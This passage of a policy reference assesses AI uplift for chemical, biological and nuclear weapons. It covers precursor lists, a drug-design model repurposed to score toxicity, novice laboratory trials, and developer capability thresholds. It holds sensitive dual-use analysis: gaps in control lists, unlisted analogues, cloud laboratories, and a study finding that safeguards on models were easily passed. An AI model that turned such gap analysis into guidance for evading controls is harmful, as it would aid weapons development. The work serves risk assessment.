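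Members may export Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other members. A non-member that wants Schedule 3 chemicals has to certify what it will use them for and promise not to pass them on. The Australia Group, a forum of states that coordinate their export controls, keeps a further list of precursors. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023), in *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list*, explain that this list names each chemical individually and propose adding whole families, which would also cover chemicals that nobody has thought to name.

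The lists work only if customs officers can use them. Officers often compare export papers with the lists by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes a prototype program that would automate the comparison.

Someone buying a small amount inside one country may never face any of these controls. The Convention requires members to take "necessary measures" against misuse but lets them choose which ones. The OPCW's suggestions include reporting requirements and codes of practice. For example, a supplier might ask what a customer wants a chemical for and tell the authorities if the answer makes no sense. How well this works depends on the country and the supplier.

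| Control | What it can catch | Tiers it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and routine inspections | Misuse of a declared plant | State programmes |
| Challenge inspections | A hidden site in a member state | State programmes |
| Transfer rules and export lists | Suspicious purchases across borders | State programmes that rely on imports; organised groups |
| Supplier checks and reporting | Suspicious individual orders | Novices, trained individuals, organised groups |
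| Security at industrial sites | Theft or diversion of toxic chemicals | Novices, trained individuals, organised groups |

The most elaborate controls therefore apply mainly to governments. The OPCW acknowledges that states did not design the Convention specifically to deal with terrorism, although the Convention requires members to make chemical weapons a crime for individuals too. Suppliers and police are far more likely than international inspectors to stop a lone attacker.

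### Toxic industrial chemicals

Some chemicals are dangerous enough to use as weapons just as industry makes them. The OPCW's example is chlorine, which attackers have used in recent years. It is not on any of the schedules because factories worldwide need it. Using it as a weapon is still a crime under the general purpose criterion, but a government can't ration chlorine as it rations a Schedule 1 chemical, so it has to rely on guarding sites and preventing diversion.

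Toxic industrial chemicals don't have to be synthesised, so the usual argument about precursors doesn't apply to them. An attacker who has one doesn't need help with chemistry. A chatbot could still help with planning, such as choosing a target and a time, but it could give the same sort of help to someone with a bomb or a gun. Toxic industrial chemicals are probably the chemical weapons most accessible to novices, and also the ones where AI adds least.

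In just over half of the 387 chemical plots in the POICN database, the plotters used an agent. Many of them probably used ready-made chemicals. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how often people succeed when they try to make an agent themselves, and that success rate could be much lower.

### Can AI weaken the precursor barrier itself?

Jogalekar disputes the standard claim that precursors are a physical obstacle that better information can't overcome. Controls on precursors depend on lists, which are limited by what their compilers know about what an attacker might use. Software can now search for unlisted molecules that would act on the body as known agents do, and it can propose different ways to make a given molecule. Chatbots are beginning to offer such tools to people who can't write code.

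Governments change the schedules slowly and by consensus. They added one new type of nerve agent 27 months after its first use. If designers can move faster than that, knowledge starts to substitute for access. In the chain model, M would no longer be fixed, because raising K would also raise M.

Jogalekar describes the effect as "marginally but consequentially more probable", not a surge in home-made nerve agents, and accepts that some of the tools are still immature. The article proposes classifying chemicals by what they do to the body instead of by their structure, and having regulators use the same software to look for gaps before attackers do.

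Part of the argument rests on a 2022 experiment described in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The organisers of a Swiss conference on science and weapons control asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs for rare diseases, to speak about how people might misuse its technology. The company's software proposes and scores new molecules, and it normally gives lower scores to any that a second model predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers changed it to favour predicted toxicity instead.

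In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included several known warfare agents that had not been in the training data, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The researchers did not narrow down the list, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. Ekins, who runs the company and co-wrote the paper, recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details. He has since asked whether anyone should have done the work at all.

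The program generated known agents that were not in its training data, so it was evidently searching among the right kinds of molecules. The claim that other molecules would be even more toxic deserves less trust, because it is only a prediction about chemicals unlike those in the training data, and nobody has checked it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, similarly says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine, but nothing about the toxicity of any particular molecule.

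### A design is not a product

Soon after the 2022 paper appeared, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. She thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the software could help produce a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. Both can be right, because generating candidates faster shortens a project only if the later steps are feasible.

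In *A different shade of grey*, the computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022) gave further reasons for doubt. The models could not reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and toxicity is only one of several properties that a usable weapon needs. Attackers also did not need new agents, since existing ones are lethal enough.

Perhaps the most important reply comes from Margaret Kosal, a security specialist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who was interviewed for *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024). She said that making a toxic chemical and storing it safely until an attack takes expertise, even when the chemical is familiar. An unstudied chemical is harder still, because the maker doesn't know how it will behave.

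This reveals a drawback for attackers in Jogalekar's scenario. They can draw on decades of published chemistry only while they stick to known agents and known methods. Avoiding the lists makes their technical work harder, because they lose much of that literature and have to depend on a program's predictions and their own skill.

The chain model can show who would gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using unlisted chemicals makes an attacker four times as likely to get the materials. If the unfamiliar chemistry cuts a novice's chance of managing the practical work to a quarter of what it was, the two effects cancel and the novice gains nothing. If it cuts an experienced chemist's chance only to three quarters of what it was, the chemist becomes three times as likely to succeed.

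Some of the replies work better against the 2022 paper than against Jogalekar. Attackers have good reason not to invent new agents when known ones are lethal enough, but suppliers and governments watch the ingredients of known agents. Von Csefalvay conceded in 2022 that attackers would be interested in an agent that needed no listed substances, but dismissed the worry because the models of the time did not help with that. Software has since become better at planning how to make chemicals, so this answer is weaker now. Kosal's point about unknown behaviour holds up better, though it applies fully only to new agents, because a known agent made by an untested method still has known properties.

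The general purpose criterion is also a partial answer. It bans any chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if the chemical is unlisted. That helps a prosecutor who can prove intent, but a supplier who receives an order for an unlisted and apparently harmless chemical can't see what the buyer intends. Jogalekar is therefore right that new agents can go unnoticed when the lists are static, but wrong if the argument is that those agents are legal.

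The remaining obstacle is dispersal. Jogalekar considers nerve agents easier to deliver than plant toxins, which seems fair as a comparison. But Aum's crude release in Tokyo killed far fewer people than the cult wanted, and a better molecule would not have solved the dispersal problem.

### What the OPCW and its advisers have said

The OPCW began to discuss AI regularly in this period. The Director-General told its Scientific Advisory Board that AI remained a priority but asked the board to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). Fernando Arias, then Director-General, spoke at a meeting in Shanghai of the need to assess the risk of misuse, including by non-state actors (DGE Europe, *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*).

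The 2026 report by the OPCW's expert group agrees with Jogalekar more than the standard claim would suggest. The experts write that planning software can make working out a synthesis technically easier and faster. They accept that many possible relatives of known agents fall outside current controls, and recommend that the OPCW use AI to map them. They also think it is increasingly feasible for people with limited formal training in chemistry to pick out toxic molecules with prediction tools.

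This last judgement is about choosing a molecule, which falls far short of making one. The group also based its conclusions on 26 presentations and published research, not on tests of what people can do with the tools, and it suitably hedges many of them with "may" and "in principle". The report is good evidence that informed people take the dispute over lists seriously, but it doesn't establish how much practical help an attacker would get.

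The experts want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer chemical design and planning software, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are. They also propose giving national authorities warning signs of misuse. But the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can talk to software companies and advise governments, but it can't inspect AI models the way it inspects factories.

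### Who could turn the help into a weapon?

AI makes the chemistry easier for a novice to understand but adds only a little capability, because the novice still has to obtain controlled chemicals, do dangerous work for the first time and notice when the chatbot is wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* identifies novices and highly skilled individuals as particular concerns, on the grounds that they could use chemical knowledge without much laboratory infrastructure. That premise holds for industrial chemicals and perhaps crude poisons, but not for nerve agents, where infrastructure is a large part of the difficulty.

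Trained individuals are a harder case. Someone with a chemistry degree and a few years of lab experience can recognize bad advice, carry out sound instructions and describe a failed reaction clearly, so they may lack only specialist knowledge. If AI does open ways around the lists, trained individuals are also the lowest tier of attacker that could use them.

The view that trained people gain more from AI faces two serious objections. They could already read the literature, so AI may mostly save them time, whereas a novice starts from almost nothing. Trained people also have to pass supplier checks, and a chemist who can't get precursors is stuck however good the plan is.

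The first objection is strong if uplift means a gain in knowledge, but much weaker if it means a greater chance of producing a working weapon, because novices can't use most of what the chatbot explains. People with some training probably gain more than novices, although controls on precursors limit how much. Nobody has measured the difference, and a trial comparing the two groups on harmless laboratory tasks would be more useful than another multiple-choice test.

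Organised groups are the non-state attackers best placed to use AI to make a chemical weapon, because they have specialists and can keep going after failures. Production scale also matters more to them. Aum could make its agent but never got its bulk plant working, and it isn't clear that AI would have changed that. The OPCW's experts write that AI tools can help with planning a synthesis and choosing reaction conditions, but they count scaling up among the skills that chemists learn through experience. Such groups are rare, and buying in quantity exposes them to more controls than a small order does. But a group that has already passed those controls could gain a lot from any tool that helped with production problems.

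States need the least help with traditional agents. A government with a chemical industry has the chemists, the factories and lawful reasons to hold many of the materials. AI could help it design new agents, which other countries might find harder to identify or prepare for. Kosal names a sophisticated state programme as the kind of highly motivated actor for whom design tools might lower barriers. Von Csefalvay is sceptical even of this, since states have been able to search for new agents by computer for years, with few visible results. However, a secret programme would not publish its successes, so their absence isn't very reassuring.

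### What would loosen the constraint

Automated laboratories are the development to watch. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The OPCW's experts cite a count of 15 organisations that offer cloud laboratories. Most automated laboratories still serve advanced research, but the equipment is becoming more standardised and easier to buy.

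Such a service could remove two obstacles, because the customer would neither handle the chemicals nor order them. The experts warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then reveal only part of the activity. In principle, novices would gain the most, because they have the least practical skill.

Even so, responsibility for checking the buyer would pass from the chemical supplier to the cloud laboratory, which would have to know its customers, review their requests and be willing to refuse. A cloud laboratory also keeps a digital record of every job, unlike a private workshop. If providers check carefully, an attacker could be worse off using a cloud laboratory than a rented garage, but one careless provider could serve customers anywhere in the world.

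The constraint could also loosen without any advance in AI. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Any old stocks that remain as a result would be finished or nearly finished weapons. A group that obtained them would need neither precursors nor a chemist, and a chatbot's help with chemistry would add little.

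## Biological weapons: can AI replace the skill that attackers lack?

Someone making a biological weapon can start with a small amount of an organism and grow more, whereas a group that wants more nerve agent has to buy more ingredients. Hospitals, universities and food companies also routinely use much of the necessary equipment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos (2025) contrast this with nuclear weapons, which governments can limit by controlling fissile material. They regard skill as one of the main barriers for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.

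Materials still matter when an attacker can't get a dangerous organism and tries to order its DNA instead. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of known threats. This screening resembles the controls on chemical precursors, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts it among the areas where the rules have gaps.

If a lack of skill is the main thing stopping attackers, AI could matter more for biological weapons than for chemical ones, provided it can teach skill as well as facts.

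### How much of a skill can words convey?

Long before chatbots existed, specialists argued about whether written instructions are enough to make a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes the best-known case that they are not. Government programmes with plenty of money and documents still struggled, because much of the know-how belonged to particular people who had worked together for years. On this view, a chatbot improves on written documents but does not replace that know-how.

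Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Writing for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they distinguish muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and knowledge spread across a team. They also rank skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the easier skills, so a lack of laboratory experience protects the public less than many people assume.

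The ranking is useful because it turns a vague dispute into a question about which skills a particular attack needs. The evidence about learning speed is weaker. It draws on the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an annual competition in engineering biology, but students in a competition usually have teachers, teammates and a proper laboratory. Simple methods also have a poor record. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the product was impure. But ricin doesn't multiply or spread from person to person, so we can infer little about contagious agents from these failures.

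RAND, an American research institute, has published work on both sides of this question. In January 2024 it reported an experiment in which teams planned a fictional biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The chatbots were public ones that sometimes refused to help, and the models are now about three years old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

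At the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in another RAND publication that safety tests that rely on the tacit knowledge barrier create a false sense of security. They described a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and reviewed past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they listed what makes a technical project succeed, and they thought a language model could put every item into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case and judged the models' guidance accurate.

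The bomb-maker is good evidence that a determined person can do hard practical work alone. But he did chemistry, and Danzig argued from the case of Aum Shinrikyo that recipes work better for chemists than for people growing bacteria. The conversations with the models also tested only the instructions. Brent and McKelvey know enough to ask good questions and spot bad answers, but a novice may not be able to do either.

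Evidence from tutoring gives some support to the view that AI can pass on tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) had models write out what skilled tutors do when a student makes a mistake, then gave that guidance to novice tutors. Good tutors often can't explain what they do, so their skill is tacit. But it consists mostly of choosing words, which makes it about the easiest kind of tacit knowledge for a language model to capture.

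### Novices at a computer

Measuring how much a novice gains from AI requires comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of difficult biology problems, all done on a computer.

The participants were 57 novices. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and worked through written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long coding or design task, either with AI or without. Those with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

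AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On questions about practical problems in virology, AI raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that expert virologists scored without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

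The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Many of the novices evidently asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers.

AI also made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper, which they suspect removed AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have been finding and explaining the right source. The evidence for this is rather weak, because part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to answer.

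Safeguards seem to have done little, since almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past them. But nobody in this study handled a living cell, so it measures only the knowledge part of the problem.

### Novices in a laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to use real equipment to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a routine job that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet for help, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

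On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. These groups are far too small to show whether AI helped. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

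The researchers' observations are more informative than the score. During preparations, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and interpret video, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial for the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025.

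The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received the same goals but no procedures, and had to work out which supplies to use. The tasks safely imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

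The trial had only nine successes, too few to tell us much about AI's effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would have only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

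Forecasters had expected many more people to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

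The other results lean towards AI helping a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the range includes no effect and a reduced chance of success. AI probably helped modestly, and the results don't justify concluding that it made no difference.

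More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although this skill was thought to require an apprenticeship. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people learn basic skills quickly. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos can show hand movements that text can only describe, so some tacit knowledge that helps attackers was already available to anyone with an internet connection and doesn't count as uplift from AI.

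### Why did large gains on paper become small ones at the bench?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that novices' lack of manual skill in following good instructions only partly explains the result. With other researchers from SecureBio and RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

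Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right components. But many of them had ordered a whole range of components and then used the wrong ones. The new count looks quite different:

| Stage of the DNA task, AI group only | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
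| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 | 41% |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 failed because of poor choices at the computer, and 17 of the remaining 29 failed at the practical work. Each obstacle stopped somewhat more than half of the people who reached it. The models had often given bad advice, so much of what looked like missing hand skill was missing knowledge, which better models can fix.

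If all 60 had started with a workable design and 41% of them had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable design may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The DNA task was also only one of the three core tasks, and only four of the 12 people who completed it completed all three.

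These errors occurred even though the AI group had access to OpenAI's o3. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts write the questions in such tests, so the questions use the correct terms and include the details that matter. A novice may leave out a detail that would have changed the answer, and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

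Written tests also usually mark each answer separately, whereas one bad decision can ruin an experiment. Someone who makes ten independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). If each decision had a 99% chance of being right, that figure would rise to 90%. Better models can therefore seem to make little practical difference for a long time before small improvements in reliability start to have large effects. In a real laboratory, people can notice a failure and try again, so a single mistake matters less than this calculation implies, but they have to know what went wrong.

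### Would the newest models do better?

AI can probably replace the skill that attackers lack, although nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of late-2026 models comparable to the trial of mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the DNA task and handled badly worded questions much better. Both changes would help novices in particular. The earlier trial's result is therefore decent evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about today's.

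Today's models still have trouble with more demanding tests. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on writing complete plans for assembling DNA, whereas Hong and colleagues gave their participants a simplified version of such work. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, scored 30.6%. On the part that required a detailed laboratory procedure, it failed 14 of the 50 tasks even with ten attempts at each. When it failed, it often nearly had a working plan but missed an error that an experienced biologist would routinely check for. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge.

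The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found much the same pattern, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Models had improved at answering biology questions but struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. The article also reports that the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

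Researchers are also running out of useful tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many existing questions are no longer informative. Worryingly, recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks they consider most relevant to real risks, though they chose those tasks on theoretical grounds rather than on evidence that they predict success in a laboratory.

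Developers have started to test AI on messier laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because most tests use tidy figures from published papers, while real laboratories produce failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results. These tasks come closer to testing the judgement that a novice lacks, but they still don't test the person who has to carry out the next step.

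*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a GovAI article by a co-author of the 153-person trial, suggests that researchers run such trials every six months. Frequent trials are needed because models change quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced many of the models. The article says the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, not cost.

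### How Anthropic judges its newest models

Developers can't wait for a perfect trial before they release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it could in effect replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

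In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. That same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again placed the model between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty". In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

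These judgements are hard to check from outside. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision relied heavily on tests by human experts, possibly fewer than ten of them. A group that small could easily miss a serious capability, or give a different answer if one or two members changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about the newest model but doubts that the company's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

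The lower threshold can be reconciled with Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no significant benefit on its main measure. Anthropic says its models could meaningfully help people with basic training, but the trial used much older models, and many of its participants had less training than that. Developers also have good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, because they can remove a safeguard later but can't undo an attack.

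Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, for instance to do biomedical research. If the safeguards work, an ordinary attacker gets less help than the tests of the unrestricted model suggest.

### Novices and trained scientists

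The 153-person trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a well-stocked laboratory, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks. A real novice would have to find premises and supplies, and connect all the steps without attracting attention. But a real novice could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial did not allow. GovAI's article says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

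For now, AI probably enables few complete novices to make a biological weapon. It can explain almost any concept and find a source, but a beginner still has trouble knowing what to ask and when to distrust the answer. But these difficulties have protected less since mid-2025, because newer models make fewer mistakes that a beginner would have to catch.

Trained people can follow instructions and describe a failure clearly, in biology as in chemistry. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with even basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The near misses in *BenchBench-Cloning* also suggest this, since a plan with one bad error is useless to a beginner but may be quite valuable to someone who spots the error.

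There is little direct evidence for this. In an OpenAI test of GPT-4 published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats. AI improved the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote virology protocols. Scores were 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best protocols were not fully workable. These results show that AI can still help trained people a lot with written tasks, but no published trial has measured how much it helps them with laboratory work.

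Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience benefited more from AI, and found no sign that they did. But they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and they had excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience, so their participants were too similar in experience to settle the question.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient. The gain is impressive, but it was in one step, carried out by professionals in a proper laboratory. A step that already works well enough won't hold up an attacker, so making it far more efficient may change little.

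The objection from chemistry, that trained people could already read the literature, applies here too. Its strength depends partly on whether we measure relative or absolute gains. In the invented example from the start of this reference, AI raised a novice's chance of success from 0.75% to 3%. Suppose a trained person starts with 0.6 for knowledge, 0.4 for skill and 0.5 for materials, and AI raises knowledge to 0.85 and skill to 0.5. That person's chance of success rises from 12% to about 21%. The novice's chance has quadrupled while the trained person's has less than doubled, but the trained person has gained about 9 percentage points and the novice only about 2.

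With these numbers, novices would add more successful attacks than trained biologists only if they made more than about four times as many attempts. They might, because there are far more of them, but most would give up early, many before making a serious attempt. It therefore makes sense to worry most about each trained person who wants to cause harm, while watching for when AI makes novices capable too.

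Apart from DNA screening and restrictions on dangerous organisms, trained biologists also face fewer controls on materials than trained chemists do. More knowledge or skill is therefore more likely to increase the chance of success.

A plot in India shows that a scientific education isn't always enough to make a biological weapon. Alexe reports that police in Gujarat arrested members of a cell in November 2025 before it could carry out an attack. A doctor from Hyderabad had allegedly tried to make ricin in his flat, with two younger accomplices and a handler from an Islamic State affiliate. He had used search engines and at least one public chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers, but investigators concluded that he had failed to isolate the toxin.

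The case is one of the few in which a suspected attacker is known to have used AI while working on a weapon of this kind. It is unclear how much the chatbot contributed, because he could have found similar information with search engines. A medical degree involves little training in making or purifying toxins, so he was closer to a novice in the skills he needed than his title suggests. The sender of the anthrax letters, by contrast, had spent years working with the organism, if the FBI was right.

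### Organised groups and states

An organised group can hire people with different skills, so it may need AI mainly for the expertise its members still lack. If Aum Shinrikyo's virologist had learned from an AI model that the cult's anthrax strain was harmless, he would have had the laboratory, assistants and time to act on that, unlike a beginner working alone.

Jia and colleagues' category of knowledge spread across a team also matters here. A new group has to learn how to pass work from one specialist to another, record what it has tried and agree on why something failed. AI can help with records and explanations, but it won't necessarily make a secretive group cooperate. Aum's members may have found it hard to tell their leader that a project wasn't working, and better technical advice would not have changed that.

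Even so, organised groups are probably the non-state attackers who could do the most with AI in biology. Anthropic's June warning about well-resourced attackers fits this view. Such groups can pay for equipment, recruit someone with the right practical skills, and use AI to fill gaps in their expertise. They would still have to keep the agent effective and deliver it, and the published trials cover neither step.

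An established state weapons programme already has trained staff, laboratories and organisms, so explanations of basic techniques are of little use to it. AI could instead speed up its research, or let it attempt work for which it has too few experts. Anthropic's higher threshold is meant to capture the second possibility. A new state programme might gain more than an old one, because it has money and buildings but doesn't yet have an experienced team.

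Such help would also be difficult to keep from a government, which can train its own models, buy equipment openly for medical research and employ scientists whose requests look legitimate. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state.

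## Nuclear weapons: what can AI do for someone without fissile material?

A government can openly buy most of the equipment for a biological weapon, but not the fissile material for a nuclear one. Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium exists in nature in a usable form, and the governments that hold stocks guard them closely. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

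### Making fissile material, or stealing it

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a weapons programme has to raise that share, a process called enrichment. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and another plant then has to separate it from intensely radioactive fuel. Only governments, or companies under their control, have built enrichment or separation plants on the scale a weapon requires.

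These plants are also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that producing fissile material causes detectable emissions or requires large, visible buildings, whereas the final work on a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrate on the material. They largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991, partly because they focused on the sites that governments declared. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

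Someone who can't make fissile material has to steal it or buy it from a thief. Armed guards, fortified barriers and computer security protect most of it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Thefts do happen. The authorities recovered the material in most known cases, but many of those cases became known only because someone was caught with it.

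Only state programmes can produce fissile material. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with tens of millions of dollars, got no further than looking for uranium ore. Organised groups could in principle steal fissile material or buy it illegally, as could a trained individual who works at the right facility or knows someone who does. A novice has almost no chance of doing either.

A terrorist group has to get fissile material from someone else, and understanding the science doesn't help much with that. A government can make its own, and how well it does so depends on its engineers. In the chain model from the start of this reference, AI therefore leaves a terrorist group's score for materials (M) close to zero unless it helps the group steal the material. For a new state programme, AI could raise M as well as the scores for knowledge and skill.

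### Public physics and secret designs

Textbooks explain fission and chain reactions, and histories describe in general terms how the first bombs worked. Governments keep the engineering details secret, including exact designs and what they learned from testing them.

The line between public and secret information is not always clear. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act can make information about weapon design secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person used only public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, gives the best-known example. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the device, so we don't know whether it would have worked. But AI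 models are very good at combining public information as Phillips did, so a model might produce secret information that its developer never had.

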